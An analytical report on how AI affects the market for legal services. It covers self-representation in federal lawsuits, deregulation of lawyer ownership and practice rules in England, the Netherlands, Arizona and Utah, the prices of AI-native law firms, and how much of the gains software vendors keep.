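As self-represented cases rose, federal cases with lawyers also rose, by 21% between fiscal 2022 and 2025 in the 89 districts Zhang and colleagues studied, from 169,308 to 205,232. But 2022 was a low year, and the 2025 figure is still 3% below 2019, while self-represented cases are 62% above their 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson compares longer periods before and after ChatGPT's release and finds that filings by represented plaintiffs fell by 3.2%.

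Those counts don't rule out the possibility that some people used AI instead of hiring a lawyer. If all 19,143 of the self-represented cases added between 2022 and 2025 had come from people who would otherwise have hired one, there would have been about 224,400 cases with lawyers in 2025 without AI, or 6% more than in 2019. Growth of that size is quite possible, so the counts are consistent with anything from no lost clients to a loss of nearly a tenth of the cases lawyers would have had.

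Americans' household spending on legal services, which covers much more than lawsuits, fell by about 0.3% a year in the 2010s after adjusting for prices. In 2025 it was 12.1% above that trend. AI cannot have caused most of this gap, because spending was already 8.9% above the trend in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. But if people were replacing lawyers with chatbots on a large scale, spending should have dropped back towards the trend, and it did not.

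Spending figures could easily miss a loss of clients in these lawsuits, though. If lawyers had lost a client paying $10,000 in every one of the 19,143 cases, the total would be $191 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $112 billion that households spend on legal services a year. The figures are more useful for ruling out a collapse in everyday work such as wills, divorces and house sales, which brings in far more money than federal lawsuits do.

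The types of case are a better clue to which lawyers are at risk. Plaintiffs in social security appeals represented themselves less often than before, although these cases also involve a lot of writing. The law caps what their representatives can charge, and lawyers take most of the claims. People seem to keep a lawyer when one is cheap and easy to find. Civil rights plaintiffs often cannot find one, and a quarter of them were already suing alone before ChatGPT. Most of the growth in self-representation is therefore in a part of the market that lawyers largely did not serve, which suggests more new demand than substitution for lawyers. The lawyers with the most to lose are those who charge individuals by the hour for paperwork that a chatbot can produce.

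## New kinds of legal provider, the rules that admit them and the software vendors

A chatbot can draft a tenant's answer to an eviction suit, but in most American states the company behind it cannot sell the tenant legal advice, because rules against the unauthorised practice of law reserve that work for licensed lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 also bars lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers or owning a firm with them. Most states follow it, so only lawyers can own law firms there, as Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains.

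### How the rules can hold prices up, and the case for them

Suppose software can, for $5, answer a tenant's question about withholding rent. If the vendor may sell it only to lawyers, the tenant also has to pay for some of a lawyer's time. The price she pays then depends on how hard lawyers compete, and very little on the cost of the software.

The ownership rule limits who can fund a cheaper kind of firm. Suppose 50 partners consider spending $10 million on software that would save them $3 million a year. Each would pay $200,000 and get back $60,000 a year, so a partner who retires in two years would lose $80,000 and would probably vote against it. An outside shareholder could sell the shares at a price that reflected the later savings. Outsiders also cannot start a cheap rival firm, so partners have less reason to cut their prices.

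The case for the rules starts with the fact that buyers find legal work hard to judge. Stephen and Love (1998), who reviewed the economics of regulating lawyers, point out that a lawyer usually tells clients what they need and then sells it to them. A dishonest lawyer can recommend too much work, and a bad one can undercut good ones without clients noticing. A licence sets a minimum standard. The argument is much weaker for companies that buy legal work regularly.

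Supporters of the ownership rule also say it protects a lawyer's duty to put the client first. An investor in an injury firm might want cases settled quickly for small sums, because each fee then takes less work to earn. But a lawyer who owns the firm and works for a contingent fee has the same temptation, and one who bills by the hour can gain by refusing to settle.

Studies comparing places with stricter and looser rules disagree about the effect on price. Stephen and Love cite a 1995 American study that found little sign that licensing requirements raised lawyers' fees, although fees were lower in states where more candidates passed the bar exam. Rule changes are a better test, because researchers can compare the same market before and after.

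### House transfers in England

Until 1985, only solicitors in England and Wales could charge for conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house. By 1987, licensed conveyancers, specialists who are not solicitors, were competing with them in some areas. One professor, Ferrand, had predicted that costs could fall by 25% to 30%, according to a 1984 newspaper report, *Austin Mitchell pleased with conveyancing plans*.

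Solicitors changed their conveyancing fees before new competitors entered the market. *Competition in Conveyancing* (Domberger and Sherr, 1987) used data on what clients paid between 1983 and 1985, rather than relying on solicitors' own figures, and found that the threat of competition had already altered the structure of fees significantly. *The impact of competition on pricing and quality of legal services* (Domberger and Sherr, 1989) found that fees had fallen and that quality, measured by the time the work took, had improved. Solicitors had also just won the right to advertise and to quote fees in advance, and these results cannot fully separate the effect of that change from the effect of the threat of competition.

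Later surveys compared areas with and without licensed conveyancers. In 1989 solicitors charged less where they competed with a conveyancer. By 1992 their fees had risen faster in those areas than elsewhere, and the conveyancers had raised their fees too. Stephen and Love suggest that conveyancers need high fees as much as solicitors do, because they sell little besides conveyancing. Clients also had trouble comparing prices. In the 1992 survey, 59% of solicitors' firms had advertised in the previous six months, but only 4% had advertised a price.

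An AI company that enters the market could also base its prices on what lawyers charge rather than on its own costs. If lawyers charge $1,000 for a document, the company can win plenty of work at $900 even if the document costs it $50 to produce.

### Notaries in the Netherlands

A Dutch notary is a lawyer whom people must use to transfer a house, take out a mortgage or make certain other legal documents. Until October 1999 notaries charged fixed fees. A new law then let them set their own fees and open offices where they liked, but kept their monopoly. *Liberalisation of the Dutch notary profession* (Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard, 2005) brings together surveys of about 270 offices that can be used to estimate how the average fee changed.

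| Service | Change, 1999 to 2004 |
|---|---|
| House transfer with mortgage, three price bands | −36%, −17% and −10% |
| Partnership agreement | +39% |
| Marriage contract with two wills | +60% |
| Will | +97% |

Under the fixed fees, notaries had charged little for wills and made up for it on house sales. Once they could set their own prices, many moved each fee closer to the cost of the work, so home buyers paid less and couples writing wills paid more. Changes in inheritance law had also made family work slower.

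Property work brought in about two-thirds of notaries' revenue and family work about 15%. A 17% cut in property fees and a 60% rise in family fees would therefore lower the total bill by only roughly 2% or 3%. The study has no comparison group to show how fees would have changed without the reform.

Most clients still did not shop around. The share who compared fees rose from 8% to 14% between 1999 and 2002, and by 2004 the most expensive offices charged more than three times as much for a will as the cheapest. Notaries opened only 20 new independent offices in almost five years, in a country with about 750 offices, and a newcomer first needed six years of supervised work. *Competition and quality in the notary profession* finds that local competition was no stronger in 2002 than in 1996.

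Competition on house sales did last. Statistics Netherlands' *Notary fees down* reports that property fees were still falling at the end of 2007, as more notaries published their prices online. In 2009, about two-thirds of the country's 800 notary firms asked their professional body to campaign for minimum fees. They claimed that profits had dropped 70% that year, according to DutchNews' *Notaries call for minimum fees* (2009), though the recession caused part of the drop.

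The evidence on quality is mixed. Customers were generally satisfied. Between 1999 and 2003, complaints to the professional body fell from 309 to 254, but complaints to the disciplinary chambers doubled from 150 to 300. Half of the notaries said they complied less often than before with the rules on explaining documents to clients.

In *Competition in Professional Services Markets*, Van den Bergh and Montangie conclude from the English and Dutch cases that deregulation does not guarantee lower prices. In *Private Monopoly and Restricted Entry*, Verboven and Yontcheva (2022) use a model to predict that letting anyone qualified open a notary office would shift a large amount of income from notaries to consumers without any loss of coverage. The Dutch reform does not test this prediction, because it freed prices but left the route into the profession slow.

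### Arizona and Utah

Arizona and Utah began relaxing their rules in 2020. Arizona repealed its version of Rule 5.4 and now licenses "alternative business structures", which are law firms that non-lawyers may own, but it still requires lawyers to do the legal work. Utah set up a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can get waivers of the ownership rule, the ban on unauthorised practice, or both. One company, LawGeex, received permission to give legal advice through software, according to the Rhode Center's *The high highs and low lows of legal regulatory reform*.

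The number of firms in Arizona's programme grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. The number in Utah's sandbox fell from 39 to 11 because regulators narrowed the conditions for joining. The sandbox is due to close in 2027 and has not attracted the technology its regulators probably hoped for. Both programmes mostly serve individuals, but only Utah's has included nonprofits that focus on people with low incomes.

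Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton (2025) studied what kinds of service appeared and whom they served in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, but this does not show whether prices fell. There is reason to doubt that they did in Arizona, where many of the new firms handle injury claims. Injury clients usually pay a contingent fee, which is a share of the money they recover, so an investor who makes the work faster can keep the whole saving.

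Engstrom and colleagues found little harm to consumers. Utah had recorded only 20 complaints by April 2025, or about one for every 5,869 services. But an investigation by The Arizona Republic found that more than a dozen licensees had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer law, including by illegal robo-calling, according to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). It also found that some members of the committee that advises on licences earned money from applicants.

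Both accounts can be true. Official complaints miss clients who never realise that a lawyer served them badly, which is the problem licensing is meant to solve. But the newspaper's cases do not show that investor-owned firms treat clients worse than ordinary firms do. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, said she had yet to see any data on that.

At least half of Arizona's licensees do business in other states, and some work mainly as call centres that pass cases to other lawyers. In March 2026 the state's judicial council voted to require licensed firms to provide legal services themselves and to serve at least some people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The state's bar association had asked for tighter limits than those first proposed. Later that year the Arizona Supreme Court ruled that one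 applicant, DMX Partners, lacked sufficient ties to the state, although the advisory committee had backed it. The court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026) gives the reasons.

Other states are keeping these firms out. California has barred its lawyers from sharing fees with them until 2030, with narrow exceptions, according to the Arizona State Law Journal. Tennessee rejected non-lawyer ownership in October 2026 (O'Brien 2026, *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*). The law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson argue for non-lawyer ownership in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026). They expect investor-owned firms to put pressure on traditional ones and to serve people who cannot afford a lawyer now.

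### How investors get round the ownership ban

An Arizona licence is the most direct way to invest in a law firm in the United States. The software company Eudia opened a licensed law firm in Arizona, and LegalZoom has taken a similar path, according to the Bloomberg Law opinion column *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026). The Arizona Supreme Court (2025) also approved a law firm for KPMG, on condition that the firm's compliance lawyer audits its procedures twice a year.

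Elsewhere, investors can split a law firm in two. Lawyers own the part that practises law, while investors own a company that supplies it with technology, offices and support staff for a fee. The fee has to be a price for those services, because a percentage of what clients pay would be the fee-sharing that Rule 5.4 forbids. McDermott Will & Schulte, a large American firm, is reportedly considering this arrangement.

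Suppose the law firm pays the service company $45 million a year for services that cost $30 million to supply, leaving the investors $15 million. If AI cuts the cost to $25 million and the fee stays the same, the investors make $20 million, and the lawyers and clients get none of the saving. The lawyers could demand a lower fee when the contract ends, but changing supplier would mean replacing most of the firm's staff and systems.

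English law lets non-lawyers own law firms. The Legal Services Act also reserves only six activities, such as conducting a lawsuit and conveyancing, for authorised providers (Oxera, 2018). Ordinary legal advice is not one of them, so a tenant in England can buy it from a company that is not a law firm.

### What AI-native firms sell and charge

An AI-native law firm is built from the start around AI that produces most of the work, which lawyers then check. Wooff (2026) interviewed the founders and leaders of several such firms for *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*. The prices and methods below are the firms' own claims or come from their investors.

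| Firm | What it sells | How it charges | Who checks the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Debt-recovery letters and small claims | £2 a letter, £50 to file a claim | A co-founder, who is a lawyer |
| Crosby | Review of commercial contracts | A price per document | Its own lawyers |
| Norm Law | Deals of the kind large firms handle | A price per deal | A senior associate, then a partner |
| Covenant | Review of investment documents | A fixed fee, then hourly for further advice | Lawyers, on points the AI flags |
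| Pierson Ferdinand | Most kinds of business law | Mostly hourly, at lower rates than large firms | Partners, as it has no associates |

Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the English small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025 as the first purely AI-based firm, because such services might be better, quicker and cheaper. The SRA's chief executive called the risks "novel", according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm* gives Garfield's filing price as £50.

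In PwC's British survey, even the lowest-priced group of firms charged £264 an hour, or about £26 for six minutes. Garfield's £2 letter makes it worthwhile for a small business to chase a debt it would otherwise write off. But Garfield acts only for creditors, so people in debt will receive more claims and get no help from it in answering them.

Crosby reviews contracts for fast-growing companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Crosby's median turnaround had fallen to 58 minutes, and it was handling 1,000 contracts every three weeks, according to Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*. It has raised $86 million in all, according to Stanford CodeX's *Crosby*. One investor is Cooley, a large law firm, which would share in the profit if Crosby took work from firms like Cooley.

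Norm Law belongs to the same group as Norm AI, a software company, and has backing from Bain Capital, Blackstone and Vanguard. A client's email goes straight to an AI agent, which does the first version of the work. Norm Law's chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, previously chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the largest American firms. He told Wooff that Norm Law keeps associates because having partners check everything would waste the time AI saves.

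Eric Dodson Greenberg, a company general counsel who sits on an advisory board at Eudia, argues in *AI-Enabled Firms' Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) that AI-enabled firms pass savings to clients by design, whereas traditional firms use AI to protect their margins. This claim goes too far. New firms have to undercut the old ones to win clients, but a fixed price lets them keep any later savings until a rival offers less, and their investors will eventually want a return.

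Greenberg accepts that the new firms have yet to prove themselves over thousands of matters. They also face rivals with far more money. Kirkland & Ellis is spending $500 million on its own AI platform, nearly six times what Crosby has raised.

### How much the software vendors keep

Vendors often negotiate subscription prices privately, so outsiders have to estimate the vendors' share of the added revenue. Suppose a firm pays $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, for each lawyer. If AI saves an associate 10% of 1,800 hours, and the firm sells those 180 hours to other clients at $500 an hour and collects the usual 85.6%, it takes in about $77,000 more a year. The vendor's share of that is 8%, or 31% if the subscription is $2,000 a month. Both shares depend on the firm finding buyers for the freed hours.

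Industry figures also suggest that software vendors have received a small share of the gains so far. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported revenue of $788 million from legal professionals in the third quarter of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier. That growth amounts to about $270 million a year, while American legal revenue grew by about $41 billion in 2025. The comparison probably overstates what the company gained from AI, since this revenue also includes sales of its research databases and sales to customers abroad.

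The company is selling more, but its adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization fell to 35.5% of revenue across all its businesses, from 35.8% a year earlier. Operating profit fell 22%, mainly because the previous year's figure included a one-off gain from selling its stake in another business.

Investors expect vendors to earn much more than they do now. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, and the newsletter Tech Rundown later put its value at $8 billion. If profits level off, investors who want 10% a year on $8 billion need about $800 million in annual profit. At a 30% margin, that requires $2.7 billion in revenue, not far below Thomson Reuters' current annual revenue from legal professionals. To reach that, Harvey would have to take a large part of the existing market for legal software, or law firms would have to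 spend far more on it.

Legal technology companies raised more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a handful took a disproportionate share, according to Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research* (2026). For now, this investment can help vendors keep prices low. Sequoia Capital has backed both Harvey and Crosby, so it can profit whether law firms buy AI or lose work to it.

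Vendors can charge more later if only a few of them survive, as in tax software, or if switching is expensive. If moving a firm's documents and retraining its staff would cost $3,000 per lawyer, a vendor can charge nearly $3,000 more per lawyer than a rival over the life of the contract without losing the firm. Exclusive data, such as Westlaw's case summaries and topic index, also protects a vendor from competitors.

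Competition among the underlying AI models has the opposite effect. The value of legal technology companies fell sharply when Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude, its general-purpose model, according to Greenberg. If several general models can do the same legal task, a firm can threaten to drop its specialist product, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

When software gets cheaper, law firms gain first, and clients gain only if the firms then cut their own prices. If vendors pass on 80% of a saving and law firms pass on half of what they receive, clients get 40%. A company that buys the software for its own legal department gets the full 80%, because no law firm keeps a share.
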